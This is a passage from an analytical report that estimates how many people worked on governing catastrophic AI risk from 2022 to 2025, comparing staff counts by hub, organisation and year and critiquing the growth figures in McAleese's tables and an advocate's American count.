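The work of the Future of Life Institute's European team shows how specific policy knowledge can be. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread from January 2022, team members Brakel and Uuk said they dealt mainly with EU institutions on the AI Act, but with national capitals on a treaty about autonomous weapons, because the EU has little influence over security. They also followed the rotating presidency of the Council, where member states negotiate laws. France held it at the time, and Czechia and Sweden were next.

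People also can't easily move to wherever they are needed. *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance*, an essay from early 2022, points out that EU citizens have difficulty reaching influential positions in the United States, Britain or China. It adds that building the network and trust needed for such a position takes several years.

### Five hubs

In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, Clarke listed five geographic hubs as of January 2022 and noted that some organisations belonged to none of them.

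The San Francisco Bay Area had Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, the Partnership on AI and various technical alignment groups. Clarke thought people there were on average more focused on misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, and culturally closer to Silicon Valley and the rationality community, a movement of people who try to reason better. For Britain, Clarke listed the Future of Humanity Institute, GovAI, DeepMind, CSER, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the government. People there worried about a wider range of ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

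Clarke described Washington by the work done there rather than by the concerns of the people doing it. The American government and CSET developed, promoted and carried out American policy, and their culture was close to that of the rest of the city.

The only organisation Clarke named for the EU was the European Commission, which had drafted the first general law on AI. Clarke thought the law could lead to a "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt EU rules. The entry for China is just the country's name.

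These differences in outlook can affect what people recommend. For example, Clarke writes in the overview that if most of the risk comes from misaligned systems, governance should concentrate on the first developers to build them. Someone who worries as much about AI in nuclear command has more reason to spend time with defence ministries. But the descriptions of these outlooks are one insider's impressions of averages and are not based on a survey.

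### A split by head office

McAleese's September 2022 table gives counts by organisation but not locations, so the split below is calculated by assigning each row to the country of the organisation's head office.

| Head office | Rows in McAleese's table | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | GovAI 10, DeepMind 10, Center on Long-Term Risk 5, Leverhulme Centre 4, CSER 3 | 32 | 37% |
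| United States | CSET 10, OpenAI 10, Open Philanthropy 5, Future of Life Institute 4, AI Impacts 3 | 32 | 37% |
| Remote or spread out | Rethink Priorities 8, Epoch AI 4 | 12 | 14% |
| Unassigned | Other 10 | 10 | 12% |
| **Total** | | **86** | **100%** |

The British total consists of 15 people in London, 10 in Oxford and 7 in Cambridge. The American total consists of 18 people in the Bay Area, 10 in Washington and 4 at the Future of Life Institute, who fit neither hub. None of the 12 named organisations had its head office in the EU or China.

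The tie between Britain and the United States is a coincidence. If the errors in the rows are treated as independent, the range is 22 to 46 people for Britain and 21 to 66 for the United States. The upper end is higher for the United States mainly because McAleese allowed for up to 40 relevant people at CSET. The British total also includes a guess of 10 people at DeepMind, and the American total includes a guess of 10 at OpenAI. The table therefore shows that both countries had far more people than anywhere else McAleese looked, but not which of the two had more.

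The count is probably too low for both Britain and the United States. Including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the governance staff of the Future of Humanity Institute would raise the British figure, and including the Partnership on AI might raise the American one.

Some people also work outside the country where their organization has its head office. The Future of Life Institute counts as American here, but Brakel and Uuk made up its EU team in January 2022 and were hiring a third person. If McAleese's four included both of them, the American total would fall to 30 and the EU total would rise from 0 to 2.

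People do not always work on the policy of the country they live in. Rethink Priorities' staff, for example, worked remotely. By June 2023 it hoped to hire for four areas, according to Clarke's *Some talent needs in AI governance*. One was American regulation and legislation affecting leading AI companies, and another was China, including its relations with the West. A researcher in Europe could have taken either job, which would have increased the number of people working on American or Chinese policy but not the number based in Washington or Beijing.

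### Washington

CSET is the only Washington organisation in the table, so the estimate for the whole city is CSET's 10 people, a figure Mauricio disputed as too high. That estimate gives Washington 12% of the workforce, but its share falls to 4% if CSET had 3 people, roughly the number Mauricio had in mind.

CSET's funding doesn't show how many of its staff worked on catastrophic risk. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, and provided almost all of its money. A count based on funding would therefore include nearly everyone there. But CSET said it chose its own research projects, and that some of its researchers emphasised AI's real-world harms as well as its long-term risks.

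Other Washington employers had some relevant staff by the time McAleese made his count. Of the ten AI fellows whom Open Philanthropy supported from summer 2022, one went to CSET, two to the Brookings Institution, two to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one to the Center for Strategic and International Studies and one to the Center for Democracy and Technology. The other three were the fellows in government. Of these employers, only CSET has a row in the table.

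Some of the nine fellows outside CSET clearly worked on other things. The one in Senator Heinrich's office supported its work on energy as well as technology, and one of the two at Brookings was in its economics programme. The estimate for Washington ranges from 3 people (3 at CSET and none of the nine fellows) to 19 (10 at CSET and all nine).

Even the higher figure leaves out federal officials and permanent staff at other think tanks. The Center for a New American Security, for example, had received several Open Philanthropy grants to study dangers from advanced AI, including one in 2020 for its researcher Paul Scharre's work. McAleese's figure of 10 may therefore be too high for CSET but about right for the city.

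The 2022 table leaves out RAND, but this matters less than RAND's later prominence suggests. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI, seven months after McAleese's count. RAND may already have had a few people working on the subject at the time of the count, but the grant cannot have paid for them.

People also moved to Washington from the other hubs. The fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies had worked at CSER and GovAI, and one of the two at Carnegie had done machine learning research at the Center on Long-Term Risk before studying technology policy at Cambridge. By October 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had an AI fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. The table has a row for OpenAI but not for Blumenthal's office, so a repeat of the count using the same list would have recorded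 the fellow as leaving the field when they had only changed employers.

### Brussels

*Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance* estimates that about 5 FTE of effective altruists were working on EU AI governance in early 2022. The essay doesn't list them or give a method, but an insider could plausibly have known everyone in such a small group.

The figure counts people by the subject they worked on, wherever they lived. Brakel and Uuk mentioned that GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, both British, were contributing to EU policy or starting to. Fewer than 5 people may therefore have been based in Brussels itself. However, the figure leaves out anyone outside effective altruism who worked on the AI Act because of catastrophic risk.

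The Future of Life Institute's two people could account for a large part of the 5, although some of their time went to autonomous weapons. The other group with a known figure is The Future Society. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a copy of its entry in the EU's lobbying register, lists four people who worked on EU AI governance for part of their time:

0.75 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2 FTE

The entry dates from September 2024 and its financial data cover 2023, so The Future Society could have had fewer people working on EU policy in 2022. Its focus had also changed. It describes advanced AI systems as its focus "as of 2023", and its one listed high-level contact with the Commission in 2022 was about strategic foresight, whereas three meetings in October and November 2023 were about the AI Act. So some or all of the 2 FTE may not belong in a count of catastrophic-risk staff for 2022.

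The Future Society also shows how counting people by head office can badly undercount Brussels. The register lists the same Boston address for the organization's head office and EU office. A table like the one above would put all four people in the United States, including the director for European AI governance.

Officials are harder to count because, according to the essay, parliamentary assistants and diplomats handle several legislative files at once, while Commission staff move from one file to the next. An official who spent a fifth of the week on the AI Act would add at most 0.2 FTE, and only if that work was aimed at catastrophic risk. A few sympathetic officials could therefore have influenced the law while barely changing the total.

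Five people is very few for a law that would apply across 27 countries with about 450 million people. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, and by January 2022 the Council's draft mentioned general-purpose AI systems for the first time. Legislators still had to define the term, and the essay's author expected the debate to last until 2023. Brakel and Uuk named the lack of people as the biggest bottleneck in EU AI policy. They had a reason to stress the shortage because they were advertising a job at the time, but the estimate of five supports their claim.

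People in the field disagreed about whether more of them should have gone to Brussels. The essay also lists the arguments against this. Only 10 of 74 known projects to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) were in the EU, and none of the 10 was among the best funded. The EU had little say over military research. If artificial general intelligence arrived within about five years, EU laws might come too late to affect it.

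The Brussels effect is the main answer to the first of these points, because a company in California that sells in Europe has to follow European rules there and may find it simpler to follow them everywhere. It does not answer the point about military projects, which sell nothing to European customers, so people who expected the danger to come from companies had a much better reason to work in Brussels than people who expected it to come from armed forces.

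### China

At least one Chinese organisation, Concordia AI, belonged on Clarke's list. *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of its newsletter, describes Concordia AI as an independent institution that advises on AI safety and governance, supports AI safety communities in China and promotes international cooperation. It has no government funding or affiliation. McAleese's 2025 table lists it at 8 FTE, which could be well above its size in 2022.

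Concordia's own research suggests that fewer people in China went uncounted than the size of the country's AI industry might imply. In October 2023 it published a study of about 160 pages, the first it knew of that tried to map AI safety in China comprehensively. According to the study's executive summary, reproduced in *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), some leading Chinese experts had voiced worries about advanced AI as early as 2016, but they were exceptions. More academics discussed the risks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, but the country's two main AI conferences still held no dedicated discussion of them, and the subject became a common topic of debate only in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s.

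China had many people working on AI governance in the ordinary sense. Its regulations had created a registry of algorithms and security reviews for some uses of AI, which officials had to run. But Concordia found that the government was not using these tools against risks from the most advanced systems, although it could do so later. Those officials would not count under the definition used for the 2022 estimates.

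The study's most concrete number is that at least 13 notable Chinese labs had released preprints on AI safety in the previous year. But this was technical research, much of it on making models robust or interpretable, rather than governance work. Several Chinese experts signed the open letters on AI risk that circulated in 2023, which shows concern, but they could all have had other main jobs.

Probably few people in China worked mainly on governing catastrophic AI risk in 2022, perhaps no more than in Brussels. This is an inference from how rarely experts discussed the subject in public, and it could be wrong about government advisers, whose work outsiders seldom see. Concordia wrote that international understanding of Chinese thinking on AI safety remained limited.

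Anyone trying to count the workforce in China accurately would also have to decide where to place people with ties to more than one country. In December 2023 Concordia's founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, was also a policy affiliate of GovAI, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2023), a contributor profile from the Singapore Conference on AI. Tse would have been counted in Beijing by main job but in Britain by GovAI's list of affiliates.

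## Hiring after ChatGPT, from late 2022 to the end of 2023

In the year after ChatGPT's release, existing specialist organisations hired fairly few governance staff. The fastest growth with reliable dates was in a British government team, and the people it counted were technical researchers. Only records from the time can show this, because someone counting staff in 2025 can't easily tell whether a person arrived in March 2023 or a year later.

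### Organisations that already had governance staff

Rethink Priorities' AI governance team has the clearest record of growth. Peter Wildeford, one of the organisation's leaders, said it had 8 members in September 2022. *RP's AI Governance and Strategy team* (Aird et al., 2023) lists 11 staff in June 2023. That 38% increase in nine months amounts to three people, and at least one of them seems to have come from elsewhere in the organisation. Zoe Williams, a research manager on the team by June, is listed among Rethink Priorities' 2022 hires as an assistant to one of its chief executives.

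The team probably stayed about the same size for the rest of the year. Rethink Priorities (2023) expected to finish 2023 with roughly 47 FTE in research across all its causes, and it devoted 23% of its spending to AI:

47 × 0.23 ≈ 11 FTE

This is only a rough check, because the 23% is an average over the year and the 47 is a year-end figure.

In 2023 the team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A list of organisations started that year would include IAPS, although many of its staff had already been doing similar work under the old name.

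Across all causes, Rethink Priorities grew its permanent staff by 24%, from 58 to 72. It made 14 hires in 2023, when public interest in AI took off, down from 32 in 2022.

Several organisations did much of their hiring before ChatGPT was released. In November 2022, Rethink Priorities (2022) reported that its longtermism department, which included AI governance, had grown from 3 people to 19 since January, counting fellows and temporary contractors. AI Impacts grew from two full-time staff to seven in 2022. The Future of Life Institute was largely run by volunteers until 2021 and was still becoming a professional organisation in 2022. A comparison of staff numbers in January 2022 and December 2023 would therefore overstate ChatGPT's effect by including a lot of hiring that had nothing to do with it.

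CSET's full-time staff grew by at most 19% in 2023. CSET (2023) reported 63 full-time staff and 41 new colleagues that year, but only 10 of the 41 were full-time. Most of the others were student assistants. If nobody left, CSET began the year with 53 full-time staff. If anyone did leave, it began with more and grew by less. An earlier brochure, *CSET at Three*, also gives 53 full-time staff at about the start of 2022, and CSET's review of 2022 mentions further growth that year, which suggests that the true rate for 2023 was below 19%.

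Perhaps only a few of those 10 recruits worked on catastrophic risk, since CSET also studies biotechnology, the AI workforce, and the use of AI in cyberattacks. But its existing staff could also take up the subject. In July 2023, for example, CSET and Google DeepMind held a workshop on the risks of the most advanced AI systems.

GovAI is harder to measure. Its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* lists 25 people as of May 2024: 8 core researchers, 9 research scholars on one-year posts, and 8 non-research staff, at least two of whom were hired in early 2024. Three of the core researchers had posts elsewhere, two as academics and one at RAND. Leaving them out gives 14 researchers, compared with McAleese's estimate of 10 in September 2022. That is an increase of 40% in 20 months, or about 22% a year, but the 2022 figure is an outsider's estimate and the 2024 figure falls after the period covered here.

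GovAI also lost people to other employers in the field. Its policy team had three members in August 2022 (Anderljung, *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team*). One of them, Lennart Heim, later left to lead a group at RAND, and two other senior staff went to Anthropic. These moves did not reduce the number of people in the field, but GovAI had to replace all three before it could grow.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
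|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, AI governance team | 8 (September 2022) | 11 (June 2023) | +38% |
| Rethink Priorities, all permanent staff | 58 (end of 2022) | 72 (end of 2023) | +24% |
| CSET, full-time staff | at least 53 (end of 2022) | 63 (2023) | at most +19% |
| GovAI, three-month fellows | 12 (2022) | 24 (2023) | +100% |

A workforce of 100 that grew by 19% to 38% would have reached 119 to 138 people. Both totals are within the range of the estimates for 2022, so the growth could easily have gone undetected in a new count made with the same methods. These growth rates come from a few employers that publish their staff numbers, and they leave out new organisations and governments.

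### Organisations that started in 2023

Several groups began work in 2023, too late for any 2022 count. PauseAI and ControlAI campaign for limits on advanced AI development. The AI Policy Institute commissions opinion polls, the Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress, and SaferAI, based in France, works on how companies manage risk.

Most of these groups did advocacy, which had offered few jobs. In its 2023 career guide, 80,000 Hours wrote that there was not yet a large public movement to reduce AI risks, and that it knew of few openings in advocacy or in auditing AI companies. It expected more openings as public interest grew.

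The number of new organisations is a poor guide to the number of new people, because founders may already work in the field. A GovAI researcher who starts a campaign group, for example, does not add a person to the field. Some new groups also do mainly technical work. Apollo Research, which Rethink Priorities began to sponsor in 2023, tests AI models for behaviour such as deception, so most of its staff would not count as governance specialists.

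### The British taskforce

The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, with £100 million of funding, Computer Weekly reported. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June and found only one researcher in the department with experience of the most advanced systems. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years of experience with them and had paused a PhD to join in April.

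Hogarth measured progress by adding up the team's years of experience in frontier AI research. The taskforce's first progress report, on 7 September, put the total at over 50 years (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Its second, on 30 October, put it at 150 (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). By then the government had decided to turn the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported 168 years in January and a team of 23 technical researchers in early February.

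The last pair of numbers makes it possible to estimate the earlier team sizes:

168 ÷ 23 ≈ 7.3 years per researcher

50 ÷ 7.3 ≈ 7 researchers in early September

150 ÷ 7.3 ≈ 21 researchers at the end of October

This assumes that average experience stayed the same, which is doubtful in so small a team because a few senior professors could raise the total a lot. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept a post at Oxford, so the number of full-time equivalents may have been lower. Still, nearly all the growth in 2023 seems to have come between June and the end of October, just before the government hosted an international summit on AI safety. The total rose by only 12% in the next three months, partly because two of the early senior recruits moved on.

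These researchers tested AI models, so a count that separates technical safety from governance should put them under technical safety. Counting all 23 under governance would add almost a quarter to a workforce of 100. Their work also covered more than catastrophic risk, since one of the institute's four testing areas was AI's effects on individuals and society.

The taskforce's policy staff were in a separate team. A ministerial statement of 19 September, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), describes a dedicated group of civil servants who worked alongside the researchers. Ollie Ilott, who had led the prime minister's domestic private office, directed the taskforce. A governance count would most need to include these policy staff, but Hogarth's three progress reports never give their number. The reports use years of AI research experience as their measure, which gives the policy staff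 no weight.

Jade Leung, a well-known governance specialist who had led OpenAI's work on governing advanced AI, including regulation and safety protocols, had moved to the taskforce by October. Her move from OpenAI to the British government left the worldwide total unchanged. GovAI also lent staff to the department responsible for the taskforce, and these people could be on both employers' lists.

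The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, too late to hire many people that year. Two months after the British announcement, the department in London still had only one frontier AI researcher. At that pace, the American institute would have had almost nobody by the end of December.

### Applicants and vacancies

Some employers had plenty of applicants even before ChatGPT. Stewart and Grace report that AI Impacts had more than 250 applicants in 2022 for the five jobs it filled or was about to fill. Rethink Priorities wrote in November 2022 that every year it turned away well-qualified people it would have liked to hire, mostly because it lacked the money.

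Rethink Priorities also estimated what might stop it from growing. For growth of about 25% in 2023, close to what it achieved, it estimated a 7% chance of running out of highly skilled candidates and a 20% chance of having too few managers. For much faster growth, the chances rose to 25% and 35%. The estimates cover all its departments, including animal welfare, so they are weak evidence about the supply of the rarer candidates Clarke's interviewees wanted, who knew both AI and how a particular government worked. But they are consistent with Clarke's report that the lack of a research manager had held back the AI governance team.

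The supply of beginners grew in 2023. GovAI took 24 people on its three-month fellowships, twice as many as the year before, and hosted 13 research scholars between the start of 2023 and spring 2024. It also tried out an eight-week course on AI for people who worked in American policy or hoped to. Part of the increase may predate the public excitement over ChatGPT, because people who started a fellowship in winter 2023 had probably applied before it came out.

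Rethink Priorities (2023) thought that technical safety, and increasingly governance research, had a fairly clear series of training programmes for newcomers, while less effort had gone into a similar path for American policy work. The placement fellowships in Washington were a small exception. In September 2023 the organisation was looking for someone to start a project to fill this gap.

Demand is less well documented. GovAI wrote in its annual report that it was seeing more openings in AI governance than ever before, but gave no number. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, from August 2024, mentions a particularly large increase in governance and policy jobs and moves governance and policy above technical safety research in its career ranking. Neither source shows how many of these jobs existed by December 2023 or how many had been filled.

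### The delay between interest and trained staff

An organisation has to raise money, find a candidate, and give that person time to learn the work before public interest can produce another competent analyst. Suppose it applies for a grant in January, gets the money in April, and hires someone who starts in August. If the new analyst needs six months before their advice is useful, they are ready the following February. This timetable is invented but not unusually slow, and under it, interest that began with ChatGPT would have added very little expertise by mid-2023.

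Money was unusually scarce just as politicians began to ask for advice, and some of the field's employers were worried about paying their existing staff. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders were major donors to effective altruist causes, collapsed in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. Rethink Priorities said it would have to delay some of its most promising new projects until it found other funders. AI Impacts lost a grant it had expected for a survey, and in late December it had enough money for five to eight months. The Center on Long-Term Risk also had a short-term shortfall, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022).

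In June 2023, Aird and colleagues wrote that decision-makers wanted more work from Rethink Priorities' governance team than it could do, and that the team had enough managers to expand if it received more funding. It was already recruiting one person to work on the governance of computing power, and hoped to begin hiring for several other posts in September or October. Even on that schedule, few of the new hires would have started before the end of the year.

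Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy & Strategy General Support* records a grant of $2,916,898 for salaries and other running costs. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support (April 2024)* (2024) records a further $828,049 and mentions earlier support in January 2024, which was probably the larger grant. If so, the larger grant came seven months after the team had asked for more money. The team may have had other funding in between, and much of the grant would have paid existing staff.

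The British taskforce hired faster, reaching perhaps 20 researchers six months after the announcement. It had the prime minister's support and money already set aside. It also avoided most of the training by recruiting existing experts from employers such as DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on technical AI safety. Hogarth called persuading them to join the hardest part of the job, because the government could not match what AI companies paid. Recruiting this way builds up one institution quickly, but it cannot make the whole field grow at that speed because it takes people from other institutions.

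The dates therefore support the view that there were about as many trained governance staff in mid-2023 as in late 2022. Useful policy work may have grown faster than staff numbers, because people changed what they worked on. Most of the Rethink Priorities team's four areas of work had begun only in the second quarter of 2023. The team was moving towards short briefings, focusing more on governments and less on companies, and postponing some long-term strategy research.

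Newcomers took longer to have an effect. Heim, one of the quickest, joined GovAI as a winter fellow with little experience, then became a research scholar and a staff researcher, and was a leading figure in the field within about two years. Someone who became interested because of ChatGPT and advanced just as quickly would have reached that point around the end of 2024.

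## Counts made in 2025 and the growth they imply

Two people counted governance staff in 2025. McAleese repeated his count by organisation and got a non-technical total of 489 FTE, compared with 86 in 2022. An advocate counted about 258 AI governance staff in the United States. Both figures are far above every estimate for 2022, but much of the difference comes from who was included.

### McAleese's second count

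As of September 2025, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTE and 67 active technical organisations with 604 FTE. The total is 1,093 FTE, which McAleese rounded to 1,100. A later version of the text gives 49 non-technical organisations and 500 FTE, but its table still has 45 rows that add up to 489, so only the 489 figure has a breakdown.

For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he called an intuitive guess. Of the 45 figures, 29 are multiples of five, which suggests a lot of rounding. His 2022 table gave a range and a confidence grade for every row, but the new one gives only single numbers, so readers can't tell which ones he trusted. The category is also wider than governance, since it includes Epoch AI's forecasters and a group that supports whistleblowers.

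### Why the yearly curve can't date the growth

The post reports that non-technical organisations and staff both grew by about 30% a year, and a graph shows growth speeding up around 2023. But the graph gives every organisation its 2025 staff from the year it was founded. Adding up the table by founding date gives these totals:

| Year | FTE according to the curve | Added that year |
|---|---|---|
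| 2021 | 253 | 26 |
| 2022 | 294 | 41 |
| 2023 | 382 | 88 |
| 2024 | 478 | 96 |
| 2025 | 489 | 11 |

The curve's figure for 2022 is more than three times the 86 that McAleese counted at the time. GovAI, for example, has 40 FTE on the curve in every year since 2018, although he put it at 10 in September 2022. Holding each organisation's staff constant hides all hiring by existing organisations. The curve accelerates around 2023 only because many of the listed organisations began then, and it nearly stops rising in 2025 because few began that year.

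The curve misled at least one reader, who remarked that governance seemed to be growing more slowly than technical safety, even in the last three years. On the curve, non-technical staff grew by about 18% a year from 2022 to 2025. In McAleese's two actual counts, non-technical staff grew faster than technical staff, rising from 86 to 489 while technical staff rose from 277 to 604.

The reported 30% is hard to interpret for another reason. McAleese found that a straight line fitted the non-technical totals well, and a straight line has no constant percentage growth. Adding 40 people is 40% growth in a field of 100 but only 8% in a field of 500. He does not explain how he got a single rate, but the compound growth between the curve's first and last years matches it:

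(489 ÷ 10)^(1/15) ≈ 1.30

The starting figure of 10 is the number of governance staff McAleese gave DeepMind for 2025. DeepMind is the only non-technical entry that dates from 2010, and a start-up is unlikely to have had ten people working on AI governance in its first year. If it had one person, the same calculation would give growth of 51% a year.

### Where the other 403 people came from

Comparing the two counts directly avoids the problem with the curve but gives a suspiciously high growth rate. An increase from 100 to 500 people in three years is 71% a year, and an increase from 86 to 489 is 78%. Matching the rows of the two tables shows how much of the increase is actual growth. The figures below are calculated from the tables and do not appear in either post.

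| Group | September 2022 | September 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 organisations in both tables | 76 | 166 | +90 |
| Three government bodies dated 2023 or later | – | 85 | +85 |
| 17 other organisations dated 2023 or later | – | 110 | +110 |
| 13 older organisations missing from the 2022 table | not counted | 128 | +128 |
| "Other" | 10 | – | −10 |
| **Total** | **86** | **489** | **+403** |

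The 128 FTE at older organisations make up almost a third of the increase. All 13 of these organisations existed by the end of 2022, so some of their staff probably already had the same jobs when McAleese made his first count. The 2025 table also has no row for people outside the listed organisations, which removes 10 from the count.

#### The 12 organisations in both tables

Growth from 76 to 166 is about 30% a year. This matches the rate in the post only by coincidence, since the two calculations have almost nothing in common.

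Three organisations account for 67 of the 90 additional FTE. GovAI went from 10 to 40, the Leverhulme Centre from 4 to 25, and Epoch AI from 4 to 20. The Leverhulme Centre's increase is the least believable. The researcher there who objected to the new figure guessed that about a quarter of the 25 worked on governing transformative AI and the rest on a broad range of ethics, governance and humanities topics. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated the relevant share at some organisations and offered to lower the Leverhulme figure, but the later table still has 25.

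Using a quarter of 25, or about 6, lowers the 2025 total for the 12 organisations to 147 and their growth to about 25% a year. Epoch AI's growth also looks smaller when measured from its own figure of 9 FTE for 2022 instead of McAleese's 4. With both changes, the rate is about 22%.

Other rows may understate growth. OpenAI and DeepMind are each listed at 10 FTE in both tables, which are three years apart. Both figures were low-confidence guesses in 2022, and McAleese may have carried them over. The figures for the Center on Long-Term Risk, CSER and AI Impacts are also unchanged. The other seven organisations tripled from a total of 45 FTE to 135, or 44% a year. That rate is too high for the whole group, because some of the five organisations with unchanged figures may really have stayed the same size.

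Rethink Priorities is the only one of the 12 organizations whose count fell, from 8 to 5, probably because of a gap in the 2025 table. Rethink Priorities' AI governance team had 11 members in June 2023 and then became IAPS, which the table doesn't list.

#### New organisations

The 195 FTE at bodies dated 2023 or later are the clearest sign of growth, because these employers could not have appeared in a September 2022 count. The largest is the European AI Office, which has 50 and is the part of the European Commission that oversees the AI Act. The UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of the British taskforce, has 25 non-technical staff, and the technical table lists another 50. The American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has 10.

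It is doubtful that all 85 government staff belong in a count of catastrophic-risk workers. The AI Act covers ordinary uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, as well as the most advanced models. An official who enforces it may therefore be doing work that was deliberately left out of the 2022 estimates. But excluding officials would omit the people who put policy into practice.

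The remaining 110 FTE are spread over 17 organisations, from PauseAI with 20 to several with one or two. Not all of these organisations were new employers. The table dates MIRI's advocacy work to 2024, when its technical research ended, but the institute is much older. Its 5 advocates may include people who used to count as technical staff.

Founding dates also limit how much of this growth could have happened in 2023. Organisations dated to 2023 had 88 FTE in 2025, and the other 107 FTE were at organisations that started later. Unless some of the 2023 organisations have since shrunk, they had at most 88 FTE at the end of 2023, and probably far fewer, since several had only just begun to hire.

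The new bodies also changed where the field's employers are based. None of the 12 organisations named in the 2022 table was headquartered in the EU or China. By 2025, the European AI Office and two French groups, SaferAI and CeSIA, had 69 FTE between them, or 14% of the total. Two new Chinese bodies had 15 FTE, in addition to Concordia AI's 8.

#### A growth rate for the whole table

The overall rate depends on how large the 13 older organisations were in 2022, which neither table shows. There are three simple ways to treat them:

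| Treatment of the 13 older organisations | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of both years | 76 | 361 | 68% |
| Grew at the same rate as the 12 | 135 | 489 | 54% |
| Already had their 2025 staff in 2022 | 204 | 489 | 34% |

The middle assumption is the most natural, but 54% is only a rough figure. Leaving out the three government bodies lowers it to 44%. Correcting the counts for the Leverhulme Centre and other broad institutes would lower it further, while adding employers the table omits, such as IAPS and RAND, could raise it.

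The workforce as McAleese defines it probably grew faster than 30% a year, because new organisations appeared while existing ones expanded. But the data do not support fivefold growth.

### The Google Scholar tag

McAleese also reports growth in the number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance", from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. That is an increase of at least 88% a year, higher than any of the rates above.

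The rise is also easier to explain without new jobs. An academic who has studied automated decisions for ten years can add the tag in a minute, and has more reason to do so once "AI governance" is a fashionable term. The rise does show that more academics wanted to be associated with the subject. It would be better evidence about the workforce if someone sampled the 300 profiles and checked what their owners mainly worked on, which would take a few days at most.

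### The American count

The advocate who counted American staff wanted to show that the field had too many researchers and too few people talking to politicians. The count gives 202.5 FTE researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

The advocate built the list in a few hours from organisations' websites and LinkedIn, including only people whose public biographies mentioned work on AI governance. Researchers, fellows and policy analysts counted as research staff, and people in government relations, communications and similar jobs counted as advocacy staff. The advocate divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. Anyone who appeared to divide their time between AI governance and another subject counted as half a person.

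The count leaves out several groups that other estimates include:

- Government employees, because they are not supposed to campaign for particular policies.
- Professors without a post at a research institute, policy institute or advocacy group, and most full-time students.
- Staff of organisations that mainly do field-building, recruitment, fundraising or conferences.
- All 22 staff of Epoch AI, because it mostly predicts trends in AI and does not study how to govern it.
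- The 10 staff of the advocate's own organisation, the Center for AI Policy, which was short of funding and expected to lose them soon.

It also leaves out groups based in Britain. The advocate put GovAI at 32 FTE in research, the Center on Long-Term Risk at 12 and Apollo Research at 20. McAleese's figures from the same year are 40, 5 and 19 respectively, but he lists Apollo as a technical organisation, while the advocate counts its work as governance.

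The American count does, however, cover a wide range of views. It includes people who would not say they work on AI safety, as long as they seem to support some active form of AI governance, and excludes those who think companies should make all the decisions without any coordination. An analyst who wants rules on facial recognition but has no interest in extinction risk could be counted here, but would not have met the criteria Clarke used in 2022.

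#### Comparing the two counts

The American total of 258 looks compatible with a world total of 489, but the two lists can't both be complete on the same definition. In McAleese's table, 16 organisations clearly based outside the United States have 240 FTE. Epoch AI and the American government institute, which the advocate excluded, have another 30:

489 − 240 − 30 = 219

At most 219 of McAleese's FTE could therefore qualify for the American count, nearly 40 fewer than the advocate found. The gap probably arises because McAleese missed some American employers, as the absence of RAND suggests, and because the advocate applied a looser test of what someone must believe or work on. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason contributes because the names are private.

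The American figure of 258 can't be used to measure growth since 2022. The 2022 table has 32 people at organisations headquartered in the United States, so a rise to 258 in three years would mean the number doubled every year. Most of that apparent growth would come from comparing two different lists.

#### Is the ratio reliable?

The advocate was confident that the true ratio of researchers to advocates lay between 3 and 4, and it stays in or near that range when some of the counting choices change. Counting Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers and all 10 people at the Center for AI Policy as advocates gives 224.5 researchers to 65.75 advocates, or 3.4 to 1. The advocate also considered researchers who spend some time briefing officials. If 200 researchers each gave 10% of their time to this and were half as effective as full-time advocates, the result would be roughly 180 researchers to 65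 advocates, still almost 3 to 1.

These calculations rely on job titles, so the ratio is less reliable than it looks. A "policy analyst" in Washington might spend most of the week meeting congressional staff, and a communications director might mainly edit reports. If 30 of the 202.5 researchers were really advocates, the ratio would fall to about 2 to 1. Checking this would require asking people how they spend their time.

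The conclusion that the field should move people from research to advocacy needs further argument. The advocate compares researchers to surveyors, who are more useful when there are many builders to use their plans. The comparison fits research on a specific bill better than research on whether a policy would do harm, which can be valuable even if it persuades nobody to act.

The advocate thought that organisations that kept a low profile were making a mistake, but withheld the names, fearing that publishing them would distract from the argument about advocacy. The advocate offered to show the list to people with a specific concern about the results.

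### The 2024 extrapolation

Between the two counts, in March 2024, McAleese answered a reader who wondered what had happened to the old figure of 400. He did not recount anyone. Instead he took the 28% annual growth rate from his 2022 model of technical safety researchers and applied it to the whole field for a year and a half:

400 × 1.28^1.5 ≈ 580

McAleese suspected the true number could be much higher, because university research on AI safety might have grown faster than the new effective altruist organisations.

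Nobody counted the field in March 2024, so there is no direct check on the 580. If growth between McAleese's two counts was steady, the total would have been about 660 by then, which makes the extrapolation 12% too low. Extending the same rate to September 2025 allows a more informative test:

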